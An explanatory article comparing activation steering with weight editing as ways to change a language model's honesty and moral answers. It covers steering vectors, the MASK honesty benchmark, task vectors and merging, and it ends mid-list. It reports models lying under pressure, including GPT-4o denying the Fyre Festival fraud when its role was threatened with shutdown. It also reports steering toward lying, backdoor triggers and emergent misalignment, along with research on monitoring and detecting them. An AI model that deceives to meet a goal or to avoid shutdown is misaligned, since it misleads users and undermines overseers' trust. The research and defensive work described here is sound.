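# Changing weights or adding to activations: two ways to steer a language model's honesty and moral judgments

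## Activations, weights and what counts as honesty

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. These probabilities depend on the model's weights and activations. The weights are parameters learned in training, and they are the same for every text. The activations are the numbers that each layer computes for each token, so they change with the text. Someone who wants a model to be more honest, or to answer moral questions differently, can either add something to the activations while the model runs or change the weights beforehand. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses "steering" only for work on activations, while other authors also use it for work on weights. The wider sense is more useful for comparing the two.

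### From one activation to the next

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes the list up the stack. Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers and uses a list of 4,096 numbers for each token.

The basic step inside a layer is multiplication by a weight matrix. If h is the incoming activation, the outgoing one is Wh + b, where W is a grid of weights and b is a list of constants called the bias. Each number in the result is a weighted sum of all the numbers in h, plus its constant from b. A layer combines several of these steps. Its attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. Its other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each token separately. One matrix turns the activation into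 a longer list, a simple non-linear function acts on each entry (for instance, by setting negative numbers to zero), and a second matrix returns the list to its original length.

A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It adds its result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream: the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write one layer as two additions, leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the numbers:

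h′ = h + Attention(h)

h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

This matters for steering because anything added to the stream at layer 14, for example, stays in the total, where every later layer can use it unless one of them cancels it. After the final layer, one more matrix turns the total at the last token into a score for each vocabulary entry, and the scores determine the probabilities.

### Two places to intervene

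Activation addition relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept such as honesty corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Moving an activation along that direction should then strengthen the concept in the output. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite several kinds of representation that do not fit it.

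The usual way to find a direction is to compare prompts that differ only in the trait. Clark (2026), in *AntiPaSTO*, gives the example of one prompt that opens with "You are honest" and another that opens with "You are dishonest", each followed by the same question about the capital of France. At the last token of the prompt the two activations are about 95% the same. Subtracting one from the other removes what they share and leaves the part due to the single changed word. The average of such differences over many contrast pairs is a steering vector, v. To apply it, the user adds a multiple of v to the activation:

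h + mv

The number m is the steering coefficient. Setting m to 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a negative m pushes it toward dishonesty. A good m is hard to choose because a single fixed value often works poorly for some inputs. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* also cites several works that found the effect of steering fragile and highly sensitive to m.

A weight edit leaves the activation alone and changes the matrix that acts on it:

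(W + mΔW)h

Here ΔW is a matrix the same shape as W that holds the change to each weight. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) multiply ΔW by the same coefficient m, so a weight edit can be scaled like a vector.

An example with two-number activations shows how the operations differ. Let v be (1, 0), and let ΔW be a matrix whose only non-zero entry is 0.5, in the top left corner. With m = 1 and an incoming activation of (2, 1), either method adds (1, 0) to the layer's output. If the incoming activation is (0, 4), the vector still adds (1, 0), but the weight edit adds nothing because its output is proportional to the first number, which is zero. Clark describes activation addition as injecting a constant offset into the data, and a weight change as amplifying or damping the input-output patterns that the layer has already learned.

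The matrix ΔW normally comes from fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Each step adjusts the weights to make the wanted text a little more probable, and ΔW is the final matrix minus the original. For a square matrix that maps one 4,096-number activation to another, ΔW has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries, and every layer contains several large matrices.

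Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the number of values to train. It keeps W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and r columns and A with r rows and 4,096 columns, whose product BA serves as ΔW. The trainer chooses the rank r. With r = 8, each matrix has 8 × 4,096 numbers, for a total of 65,536, or one for every 256 in the full matrix. A steering vector at the same spot has 4,096. LoRA is less flexible than training the full matrix because the change BAh is always a combination of the same r directions. With r = 1, the edit adds a single fixed direction, as a steering vector does, except that the amount depends on h.

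### Early history

The two methods have separate origins. Turner and colleagues proposed activation addition in 2023, after a series of blog posts. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes it, they ran a single pair of contrasting prompts through the model, recorded the activations at one layer, subtracted one set from the other, and added the result at one token position during generation. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) broadened this into a programme for reading and controlling what a model represents, with honesty as their first worked example. They collected many contrasting prompts and extracted a direction for each concept using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. For weights, Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic in *Editing models with task arithmetic*. They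 subtracted a model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones, called the difference a task vector, and showed that adding or subtracting such vectors changes a model's behaviour.

### Log-odds of an answer

To find out whether an intervention has moved an answer, researchers often put a question that takes a yes or a no and look at the probabilities instead of the word the model prints. The usual measure is the log-odds:

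log( P(yes) / P(no) )

The log-odds are zero when the two answers are equally likely, positive when yes is more likely, and negative when no is more likely. Suppose a model gives yes a probability of 0.9 and no 0.1. The log-odds, with natural logarithms, are about 2.2. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the log-odds fall to about 0.4. The printed answer is still yes, so a count of changed answers would not include this case, even though the log-odds have moved most of the way to zero, where the answer flips.

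The measure extends to longer answers. Xu and colleagues compare the log-probabilities that the model gives to two matched replies, such as a favourable and an unfavourable review of the same restaurant. One weakness of the measure is that it does not show how likely either answer is. A model that is about to refuse may give yes a probability of 0.02 and no a probability of 0.01. Its log-odds then suggest a clear preference for yes, even though it would almost never give that answer.

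### Honesty and accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "honest" from "truthful", two words people often use interchangeably of language models. It compares the truth T, the model's belief B and its statement S. A model is accurate when B agrees with T and honest when S agrees with B. It lies when it makes a statement that differs from its belief and intends the receiver to take that statement as true.

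A model is honest when it says what it believes, even if the belief is false. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so, is honest but inaccurate. If it believes the capital is Canberra but says Sydney, it is dishonest, even though its belief is accurate. A model that believes the capital is Sydney but answers "Canberra" under pressure has lied, although its answer is true.

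All this assumes that a model has beliefs, which is disputed. Ren and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining a belief as the answer a model gives to a factual question when it is not under pressure to deceive, provided that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. Under this definition, a model without a stable answer has no belief on the matter and so cannot lie about it.

Across 27 models, the same study found that accuracy rose strongly with training computation (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). The negative correlation is less certain. It is weaker under other versions of the measure, and a shorter post, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, expresses confidence only that honesty does not improve with scale. Even so, a test that rewards correct answers will make a larger model look more honest simply because it knows more.

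### The MASK test

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge), a test with 1,000 public examples and 500 that they hold back to detect models tuned to the public ones. Each example concerns a proposition that can be checked. Most examples use neutral questions to elicit the model's belief, then a pressure prompt that places it in a situation where a false statement would serve some goal. The test then compares the two answers.

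Live Science's *AI models will lie to you to achieve their goals* describes one case. The pressure prompt cast GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as an email assistant to the public-relations team of a founder of the Fyre Festival, a fraudulent luxury music festival in the Bahamas. Under the prompt, the assistant would be shut down if it did the job badly, and it had to answer questions directly. When a music journalist asked whether the festival's customers had been scammed, the model answered no. When asked neutrally, the same model said that the organisers had defrauded ticket buyers. MASK counts the first answer as a lie because it contradicts the second, which MASK treats as the model's belief.

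Much of the test's design is meant to ensure that the model has a belief to contradict. The test asks the main neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, adds two related questions. These can be mildly adversarial. For example, the documentation of one implementation, Inspect Evals' *MASK*, includes a sample record in which a supposedly neutral question suggests that well-founded accusations of voter fraud are mere political attacks. The test omits the belief questions when the pressure prompt itself supplies the facts.

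A second language model then extracts each reply's position on the proposition, and a program compares the positions. On 150 examples, the final verdicts agreed with the researchers' hand labels 86.4% of the time, so small differences between two scores mean little. Nobody checks case by case whether the model intended to mislead. The scenarios are meant to imply that intent, since a false press statement has an audience to mislead.

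Evasion does not count as lying. A model that refuses, changes the subject or says that opinions vary has made no statement S that could contradict B. The headline honesty score is one minus the proportion of lies, so evasive replies and missing beliefs both raise it. Together they account for roughly 25 to 35% of cases across models in Scale Labs' public ranking, *MASK*. The effect can be much larger for a weak model. In the results of Ren and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of cases and so scores 86.9, compared with 73.4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it stated its belief honestly in only 13.9% of cases, compared with 47.6% for Claude. An intervention that merely made a model vaguer or muddled its beliefs would therefore look like a gain in honesty. Reporting the share of plainly honest answers alongside the score would help distinguish such a change from a real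 gain.

### Why a moral judgment is a different target

Ren and colleagues excluded questions whose answers are subjective or widely debated, which rules out many moral dilemmas, such as whether an employee should report a friend's minor theft. These dilemmas often have no agreed true answer T, so we can't measure accuracy. A test of moral steering has to name a value in advance, such as honesty or loyalty, and measure whether the model's answers move toward it. For a yes-or-no question, the measure is the change in log-odds toward the answer that fits the value. A large change shows that the intervention strongly affects the model's verdicts, but not that the new verdicts are better. Someone who prefers loyalty to candour would consider a large change toward honesty a change for the worse.

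The two targets also differ in whether an intervention should change belief. An honesty intervention should bring S back to B without changing B. A moral intervention usually aims to change the model's considered answer, the one it gives without pressure, which is the closest thing it has to a moral belief.

The word "honesty" appears in work on both methods, which can cause confusion. In one of Clark's examples, a model is asked whether it is acceptable to tell a white lie to avoid blame. A model steered toward honesty says no, and one steered the other way says yes. Both answers are judgments about lying, and either could be a sincere report of what the steered model would say to anyone who asked.

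## The case for adding vectors to activations

Supporters of activation addition first point out that a few hundred example texts are enough to build an honesty vector, and that the model needs no further training. The user sets the vector's strength, can vary it from token to token, and can remove the vector at any time. The vector can also be used to measure how far the activations lean toward honesty or dishonesty as the model writes. Supporters concede that the range of useful strengths is narrow, and much of the recent work tries to widen that range.

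### Building an honesty vector

Building a steering vector starts with contrast pairs. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) used 200 pairs of instructions. In one pair, the first instruction tells the model to describe the capital of France but say it is Berlin, and the second asks for a factual description.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic set out a more elaborate recipe in 2025 and called the results persona vectors. Other researchers often start from it. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) follows it for 50 behaviours, and *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) includes the recipe's data among its benchmarks. The recipe uses five system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) that call for the trait and five that call for its opposite. The model answers the same 20 questions under each prompt, which makes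 200 combinations, and a second language model scores the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which applies the recipe to altruism, keeps a pair of opposing answers only if the positive one scores at least 50 and the negative one scores below 50. Such a filter is useful for honesty too, because a model told to lie sometimes tells the truth anyway.

The next choice is which tokens to take activations from. Each prompt in Clark's pair gives one activation, taken at its last token. *Persona Matters* (2026) lists two alternatives, averaging over the prompt's tokens or over the answer's, and uses the second. Persona vectors usually come from the answer's tokens too. Averaging over the answer captures what the model computes while it is lying, whereas the last prompt token comes before the lie begins.

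The builder also has to pick a layer. Many choose one near the middle, based on earlier work. Huan and colleagues kept only the layers at which all 200 differences pointed the same way along the vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, these were layers 10 to 15. Switching off parts of the model in this range also weakened its lying the most. The most thorough approach is to try every layer. When researchers did this for honesty in April 2026, the best layer was 26 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B but 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B, so a good choice for one model is a poor guide to another.

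Most builders then take the difference of means, which is the average honest activation minus the average dishonest one. Huan and colleagues instead took the first principal component of the differences. The two methods often give similar directions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used both to contrast a model's usual assistant manner with several hundred characters it can play. The two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models they examined, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. They recommend the difference of means because the first principal component is not guaranteed to match the wanted trait in every model.

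The last choice is the steering coefficient m, which means little without a unit. Lu and colleagues scale their vector to the average length of the activations at the layer. Others scale it so that m = 1 equals the gap between the honest and dishonest averages. A strength of 4 may therefore be a much larger push in one study than in another. The builder tries several values and keeps one that strengthens the trait while the text stays coherent. This testing seems necessary, since Bas and Novak found no relation across their 50 behaviours between how far apart the positive and negative examples lay and how well steering worked (a correlation of −0.045).

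### Cost, removal and control by token

Adding a vector barely changes the time or memory needed to run a model. In the April 2026 experiments, Llama-3.3-70B took 60.9 milliseconds per token without steering and between 60.6 and 61.3 with it, depending on the method. The researchers treat these differences as measurement noise. Memory use rose by 0.3 gigabytes, from 141.7. The researchers timed one conversation at a time, so the figures don't cover a server that handles many at once.

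An operator can remove the vector just as easily, by setting m to zero at any time, and can steer one conversation while leaving another alone. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that fine-tuning is expensive, typically needs a lot of human-labelled data, and can override guardrails from earlier training. Their comparison is strongest against full fine-tuning. An operator who keeps a LoRA adapter separate from the original weights can switch that off too.

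The ability to steer each token by a different amount is a more distinctive advantage. Ordinary activation addition changes the activations at every token equally, and Heyman and Vandeputte asked whether a written instruction does the same. They took answers that a model had written under an instruction to be sycophantic (to flatter the user or agree too readily), ran them through the model without the instruction, and subtracted the activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction strongly affected some tokens and barely affected others.

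They then built a version of activation addition that imitates this pattern. A small function reads the activation h at each token and sets a strength λ for it:

λ = max(0, w·h + b)

h + mλv

Training fits the list of numbers w, the constant b and the vector v to reproduce the effect of the instruction, while the model's weights stay frozen. Because w·h is a single number, the method can score each token's activation and add nothing to those that score low. Across three benchmarks it outperformed existing forms of activation steering, particularly among highly coherent answers, and it compared favourably with prompting on two of them. The method does need training, but it adds only two lists of numbers and a constant for each layer it steers.

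### The direction as a monitor

Researchers can also use an honesty vector to measure activations. If v has length 1, the projection p = h·v shows how far an activation h extends in the honest direction. Zou and colleagues used these projections to detect lies, then added their honesty vectors to make the model more honest or subtracted them to make it lie where it had been honest. Huan and colleagues computed a similar signal for each token and found that it rose on the words that made up a lie. They illustrated this with sample answers but did not measure how often the signal would catch lies or raise false alarms.

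Lu and colleagues tested a monitor more fully, but it tracked departures from the assistant's usual manner rather than dishonesty. In conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the user, the projection stayed close to its usual level during coding and writing tasks but fell in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. In a separate test, they asked Qwen 3 32B to play a character, then gave it a harmful question. The projection during the first reply correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers in the second. A low projection is therefore only a warning sign. The characters "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon led to more harmful answers.

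### How honesty changes with the coefficient

If the vector controls lying, adding more of it should make the model more honest, and subtracting it should make the model less honest. Huan and colleagues found this in Llama-3.1-8B. When told to lie, the unsteered model was honest 20% of the time. Adding the vector at layers 10 to 15 with m = 1 raised the rate to 60%, while m = −1 lowered it to zero. They measured lying by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones, so the results reflect honesty only on questions whose answers the model knows.

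Steering reduced the model's general knowledge only slightly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the model scored 61.3% without steering and 59.7% at m = 1. Steering toward lying lowered the score more, to 57.1% at m = −0.5.

Adding the vector also made a model more honest when nobody had told it to lie. The model played a salesperson and spent three rounds of conversation trying to sell a product with known faults to a simulated buyer. Different personality prompts made it more honest or better at selling, but improving one usually worsened the other. Adding the vector also made it somewhat worse at selling, but at the same level of honesty, a steered salesperson generally sold more than one guided by prompts alone.

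### Spreading the push over layers

Huan and colleagues pushed six layers equally, while many others push only one. In December 2025, researchers tested a smoother arrangement in which the strength follows a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve over the depth of the model. In general form, the coefficient at layer l is:

m(l) = m × exp( −(l − c)² / 2s² )

Here c is the layer that gets the strongest push, and s sets how quickly the push fades on either side. With c = 16 and s = 4, for example, layers 12 and 20 get 61% of the maximum and layers 8 and 24 get about 14%. The schedule needs no training.

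The researchers tried the Gaussian schedule on seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, using the MASK test. Six of the seven were more honest with it than with either no steering or steering at a single layer.

The researchers tested whether pushing at many layers works better only because the total push is larger. They gave several schedules the same total strength on two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The Gaussian curve did better than random strengths, equal strengths at all layers, and equal strengths within a band of layers, so the shape of the schedule matters too, at least in models of this size. A plausible reason is that a gradual push never moves any one layer's activations very far from what the later layers normally receive.

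### The narrow range of useful strengths

The added vector must be strong enough to change the output but not so strong that it ruins the text. Bas and Novak tested coefficients from 1 to 20 in Llama 3.1 8B. The target trait peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then faded, while coherence and relevance to the question fell across the whole range. Over all trials, the steered answers averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompting. That average may overstate the damage at a well-chosen strength, because it includes badly chosen ones.

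Behaviours related to honesty, such as deception and manipulation, peaked lower than personas did and declined at smaller coefficients. Even so, steering produced this group of behaviours slightly more strongly than prompting the same model did (71.3 against 69.4). Steering was much worse at imitating public figures, which requires facts about them.

The range of useful strengths can be very small. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers tried to make Qwen3.5-27B answer harmful requests by adding vectors at its first 16 layers. At strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent, but only one was harmful. The number of coherent answers fell to 63 at strength 3 and four at strength 5. Early layers are a poor place to steer, so this test is unfavourable to the method, but it shows how quickly a model can go from no visible effect to nonsense as the strength increases.

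Huan and colleagues suggest one cause. Their vector moved lying activations toward truthful ones, but it also had components in other directions, and a larger coefficient magnifies those too. Another cause is that uniform addition also pushes tokens that were already honest.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

Projection-aware methods address the second cause by checking each token's activation before changing it. Lu and colleagues use a simple version called activation capping. They set a threshold t and compute the projection p of each token's activation onto v. If p is below t, they add (t − p)v to raise the projection to t; otherwise, they leave the activation unchanged. On prompts that use a persona to draw out harmful answers, capping cut harmful responses from Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B by nearly 60% without lowering their scores on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues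 chose the layers and threshold based on results from these same evaluations, so the benefit might be smaller on new prompts.

The April 2026 experiments applied the idea to honesty. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios and had the model answer each under an honest and a malicious system prompt. They averaged the activations over each answer and used logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes, to find a direction v and a boundary b between the honest and dishonest sides. In Llama-3.3-70B, this direction was close to the difference of means (an average cosine similarity of 0.94). They compared three ways of using it:

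- Uniform addition adds the same vector at every token.
- Target projection changes only tokens whose projection p is below b, and moves them all to one fixed target on the honest side.
- Mirror projection also changes only tokens below b, but adds 2m(b − p)v, so the push depends on how far below they are.

With m = 1, mirror projection puts a token as far above the boundary as it was below. At m = 4, the setting the researchers chose, a token one unit below the boundary ends up seven units above it. Tokens near the boundary move very little, so one that starts 0.1 units below ends up only 0.7 units above.

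Under a malicious system prompt, Llama-3.3-70B scored 24 out of 100 for honesty, compared with 93 under an honest one. Steering both the prompt and the answer raised the score to 75 with uniform addition, 77 with target projection and 62 with mirror projection. Steering only the answer raised it to 38, 42 and 42, respectively. The researchers suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write.

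They then kept the same vector, layer and strengths for MASK, which makes MASK a fairer test. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge preferred the steered model's answers to ordinary requests over the unsteered model's, so 50% means no loss.

| Method | MASK honesty | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.6% | 82.2% | 50% |
| Uniform addition | 77.1% | about 69% | about 9% |
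| Target projection | 81.2% | 65.8% | about 9% |
| Mirror projection | 75.5% | 78.9% | about 42% |

The improvement was largest where the model knew the relevant facts or the prompt supplied them. It was smaller for scenarios about invented statistics, which were less like the examples used to build the vector.

Target projection produced the highest honesty score, 81.2%, but also the greatest loss of knowledge. Ordinary questions produce activations near or below the honesty boundary in this model, so target projection treats them as dishonest and moves them a long way, because the chosen target was 36 standard deviations above the honest average. Muddled beliefs can raise a MASK score, so part of the 81.2% may reflect damage to the model. Mirror projection is better evidence for activation addition. Its honesty score is 5.7 points lower than target projection's, but it loses only 3.3 points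 on MMLU.

On Qwen3.6-27B the trade-off was smaller. MASK honesty rose from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%, and both selective methods stayed within about 2.5 points of the original MMLU score. But uniform addition restored honesty best under a malicious prompt, scoring 80 against 66 for target projection and 54 for mirror projection. Honest and dishonest activations overlap more in this model, so any boundary between them is less reliable.

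The selective methods worked better on toxic language, a trait with a clearer boundary. The researchers built a vector against it after designing both selective methods, and on Llama-3.3-70B all three forms of steering removed most of the toxicity. The selective methods kept the AlpacaEval score near 50% at every strength, while uniform addition lowered it to 37% at the lowest strength and to 6% at the strength that reduced toxicity most.

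The honesty vector also worked on lies that no system prompt had asked for. In Among Us, a game where impostors win by deceiving the crew, the researchers steered only the impostors. The crew's share of wins rose from 49% to 95% with target projection and to 80% with mirror projection. The researchers attribute this to honesty, arguing that the selective methods leave the model's abilities intact. But target projection did reduce Llama's abilities, so its impostors may have just played worse, which makes the 80% figure more trustworthy.

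Two further tests applied the vector to models fine-tuned after its source model was finished. In AuditBench, an investigating AI agent tries to uncover behaviours that a model has been trained to hide. It succeeded in 83 to 91% of cases with the vector and in 42 to 44% without steering. The second test used a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial data. The fine-tuning had lowered its MASK honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%, and mirror projection raised it to 74.6%. The share of misaligned answers fell only from 40.7% to 20.8%, so the vector restored honesty more fully than good behaviour in general.

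These results support the claim that one vector can be useful well beyond the examples that produced it, although steering vectors for some other behaviours are much less reliable. Tuning is still necessary. The researchers had to search for a layer to use in each model, and they estimate about a 40% chance that their methods can run permanently without fresh calibration for each use.

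## The case for weight arithmetic, merging and trait adapters

Training spreads a weight edit over whichever layers help to produce the wanted text, so nobody has to search for the best layer to steer. The edited model is the same size as the original, runs at the same speed, and needs no extra code to alter its activations. Supporters also argue that a weight edit can respond to context in a way that a fixed vector cannot, that users can add together edits for several traits, and that the same edit can help to detect a trait in other models. However, each trait needs at least one training run.

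### Task vectors

Let θ₀ stand for the original model's weights and τ for a task vector, the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones. The edited model has weights θ₀ + mτ. Setting m to 1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0.5 goes halfway there, and 2 goes twice as far. A negative m moves the model away from what the fine-tuning taught.

Subtracting a task vector gave the result most relevant to steering a trait. In *Editing models with task arithmetic*, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on highly toxic online comments, which raised its toxic output from 4.8% to 57%. When they subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, toxic output fell to 0.8%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning directly on non-toxic comments did worse on both measures (1.8% and 17.2). Subtracting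 a random vector of the same size changed nothing, so the improvement did not come from just disturbing the weights. By the same logic, someone could make a model more honest by fine-tuning a copy to lie and subtracting that task vector from the original.

Adding task vectors also worked, at least for image classifiers. A model with two vectors added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of separate specialist models, and a model with all eight kept 91.2%. The vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another, which may explain why they interfered so little.

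Task vectors can also form analogies. To classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative without any labelled Yelp reviews, the researchers combined three other vectors:

τ(Yelp sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

With a small language model, this raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.9%, while training on labelled Yelp reviews gave 91.1%. The last two vectors come from unlabelled text, and their difference captures what is particular to Yelp.

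All this arithmetic works entry by entry, so the models must have the same architecture. In these experiments they also started from the same weights.

### Contrastive weight steering

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a forum post by researchers in the MATS training programme, applies the same kind of subtraction to traits. For honesty, the steps would be:

1. As in the recipe for persona vectors, collect the model's answers to simple questions under honest and dishonest system prompts.
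2. Delete the system prompts and keep the questions and answers.
3. Fine-tune one LoRA on the honest answers, which gives the weights θ₊, and another on the dishonest answers, which gives θ₋. Both start from θ₀.
4. Subtract to get the contrastive vector, w = θ₊ − θ₋.
5. Choose a coefficient m and add mw to the original model, or to another model fine-tuned from it.

Deleting the prompts means that training has to change the model's default behaviour. If the instruction to lie were still there, the model could produce the dishonest answers by following it, as it did in the first step, and would have little to learn from the training.

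The original weights drop out of the subtraction. If the two adapters are B₊A₊ and B₋A₋, then w = B₊A₊ − B₋A₋. With two adapters of rank 8, w has rank 16 at most, so a user can store it separately and scale it as a trait adapter. (Other trait adapters learn from the model's activations instead of from written answers.)

The honest fine-tune alone would not isolate honesty because it also learns the length, layout and tone of the example answers. For example, if three weights control length, layout and honesty, the honest fine-tune might change them by (0.30, 0.20, 0.10) and the dishonest one by (0.30, 0.18, −0.10). Subtracting the second from the first gives the contrastive vector (0, 0.02, 0.20). Doubling the honest task vector would change the honesty weight by the same 0.20, but it would also change the length weight by 0.60 and the layout weight by 0.40.

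In practice, subtraction cancels only what the two fine-tunes share. If the dishonest answers tend to be longer, perhaps because an invented story takes more words, some of that difference will remain in w. Random variation between the two training runs will also remain.

The MATS researchers call their method relatively crude and regard their results as a lower bound on what it can do. Even so, it often generalized to unfamiliar questions better than activation addition did.

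### An effect that depends on the input

Because a weight edit adds ΔWh, its effect depends on the activation h. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into simple parts, shows what this means. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, apply it to the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original. With z for the directions that the edit responds to and u for the directions that it adds, the result is:

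ΔWh = σ₁(z₁·h)u₁ + σ₂(z₂·h)u₂ + …

Each term measures how far h extends along one direction and adds a proportional amount of another, with the strength set by its σ. In an honesty edit, one term might be active when a user wants praise and reduce flattery, while another is active when a user asks about the model's own mistakes and reduces denial. A steering vector would be added at full strength to every prompt, including a request for a recipe.

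This advantage is smaller against selective forms of activation addition, such as mirror projection and Heyman and Vandeputte's token-by-token strengths, where the amount added also depends on the activation. But these methods vary only the amount of one fixed direction at a layer, while a rank-16 edit can mix 16 directions in different proportions for each input. With that flexibility, the edit can also learn accidental patterns in its training answers.

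The MATS researchers also hope that working on weights will avoid problems described in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the safety organisation Apollo Research. The post argues that analysing a layer's activations in isolation tends to reveal the structure of the data rather than the features the model's own computations use. For example, if the dishonest answers often contain invented names, the difference of means will include a direction for invented names, whether or not the model uses that direction when it lies. Fine-tuning is less exposed to this problem because it adjusts weights according to their effect on the output.

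The Apollo researchers acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument. Their criticism also applies more to understanding a model than to steering it, since anyone can add a vector and see whether the answers change. And fine-tuning on the same examples could simply teach the model to invent names.

### Why small changes nearly add up

A coefficient is easiest to use if doubling it roughly doubles the effect, and adding two edits makes sense only if each still works alongside the other. Neural networks are non-linear, so neither property is guaranteed. The MATS researchers argue that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the effects are roughly linear. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that ordinary fine-tuning usually changes each weight by no more than 0.002.

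A toy network with 32 layers, each multiplying its input by 1, shows why the size of a weight change matters. If every multiplier rises by 0.1%, an input of 1 comes out as 1.0325. With a rise of 0.2%, the output is 1.0660, almost exactly the 1.0650 that a straight line would predict. But rises of 10% and 20% give outputs of 21 and 342, while a straight line from the original output of 1 through 21 predicts only 41 for the second.

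In *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and 13B for mathematics, coding and translation, then moved the weights part of the way from the original to the fine-tuned version. If the model were linear, its output would move by the same fraction. Single layers, attention parts and MLPs came very close to this, but whole models did not. In the toy network too, each layer's output is exactly proportional to its multiplier, and the curve appears only when the layers act one after another.

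Perfect linearity may not be necessary, however. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced CLIP image models with linear approximations and found that adding task vectors then gave lower accuracy, so the non-linear part of the model must help. According to *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (2026), the key condition is weight disentanglement, which roughly means that each task vector changes the model's behaviour on its own task but not on others.

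This condition is plausible for tasks whose inputs have little in common, such as reading handwritten digits and recognising satellite photographs, but less so for honesty and kindness, which both affect almost every conversation. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly cautions that addition relies on task vectors occupying roughly perpendicular parts of weight space, and that interactions between these vectors can produce behaviour that a simple linear model would not predict.

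### Detecting a trait in a later fine-tune

A contrastive vector can also be used as a detector. Suppose a company fine-tunes its model on new data and wants to know whether this has made the model less honest. It subtracts the old weights from the new ones to get τ, then computes the cosine similarity with the honesty vector w:

cos(τ, w) = (τ·w) / (|τ| |w|)

A clearly negative value would suggest a move toward dishonesty. The company does not have to find a question that makes the model lie, or even run the model.

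The MATS researchers tried this on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. They built vectors for "evil" behaviour and compared them with the weight changes from other fine-tunes. Apart from a few odd cases, they could tell from the similarity which fine-tunes had used data that causes emergent misalignment. They doubt that a developer could do much with a single, possibly unreliable number. The method might also detect only the kinds of misalignment that people already can, and it would miss bad behaviour that arises from a model's reasoning while it runs.

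Zhong and Raghunathan provide more evidence that weight changes reveal behaviour. They looked for backdoors, which are hidden trigger phrases that make a model ignore its safety training. A detector built from activations needs examples that contain the trigger, which a defender rarely has. In one poisoned model, principal component analysis separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts when it had 313 examples containing the trigger, but failed when it had 10.

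Their alternative, WeightWatch, finds the strongest directions in ΔW and flags a text if any token's activation lines up unusually closely with one of them. Across nine setups, it caught 93 to 100% of triggered outputs, with false alarms below 1%. It was less reliable on models trained to forget a topic, detecting 36 to 95% of the relevant inputs. The method combines weights, which supply the directions, with activations, which show when the behaviour appears.

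Activations alone can be enough to detect misalignment during finetuning when the developer knows which traits to look for. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven activation directions and missed 1.8% of misaligned checkpoints, with 2.0% false alarms.

### Merging several edits

Someone who wants a model to be both honest and kind can add two vectors, but they may pull some weights in opposite directions. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, handle such conflicts in three steps:

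- **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the largest 20% of the changes and set the rest to zero. This barely affects how well each vector does its own task.
- **Agree on signs.** For each weight, add up the remaining changes. The sign of the total wins.
- **Merge.** Average only the changes that have the winning sign, then scale the result and add it to the original weights.

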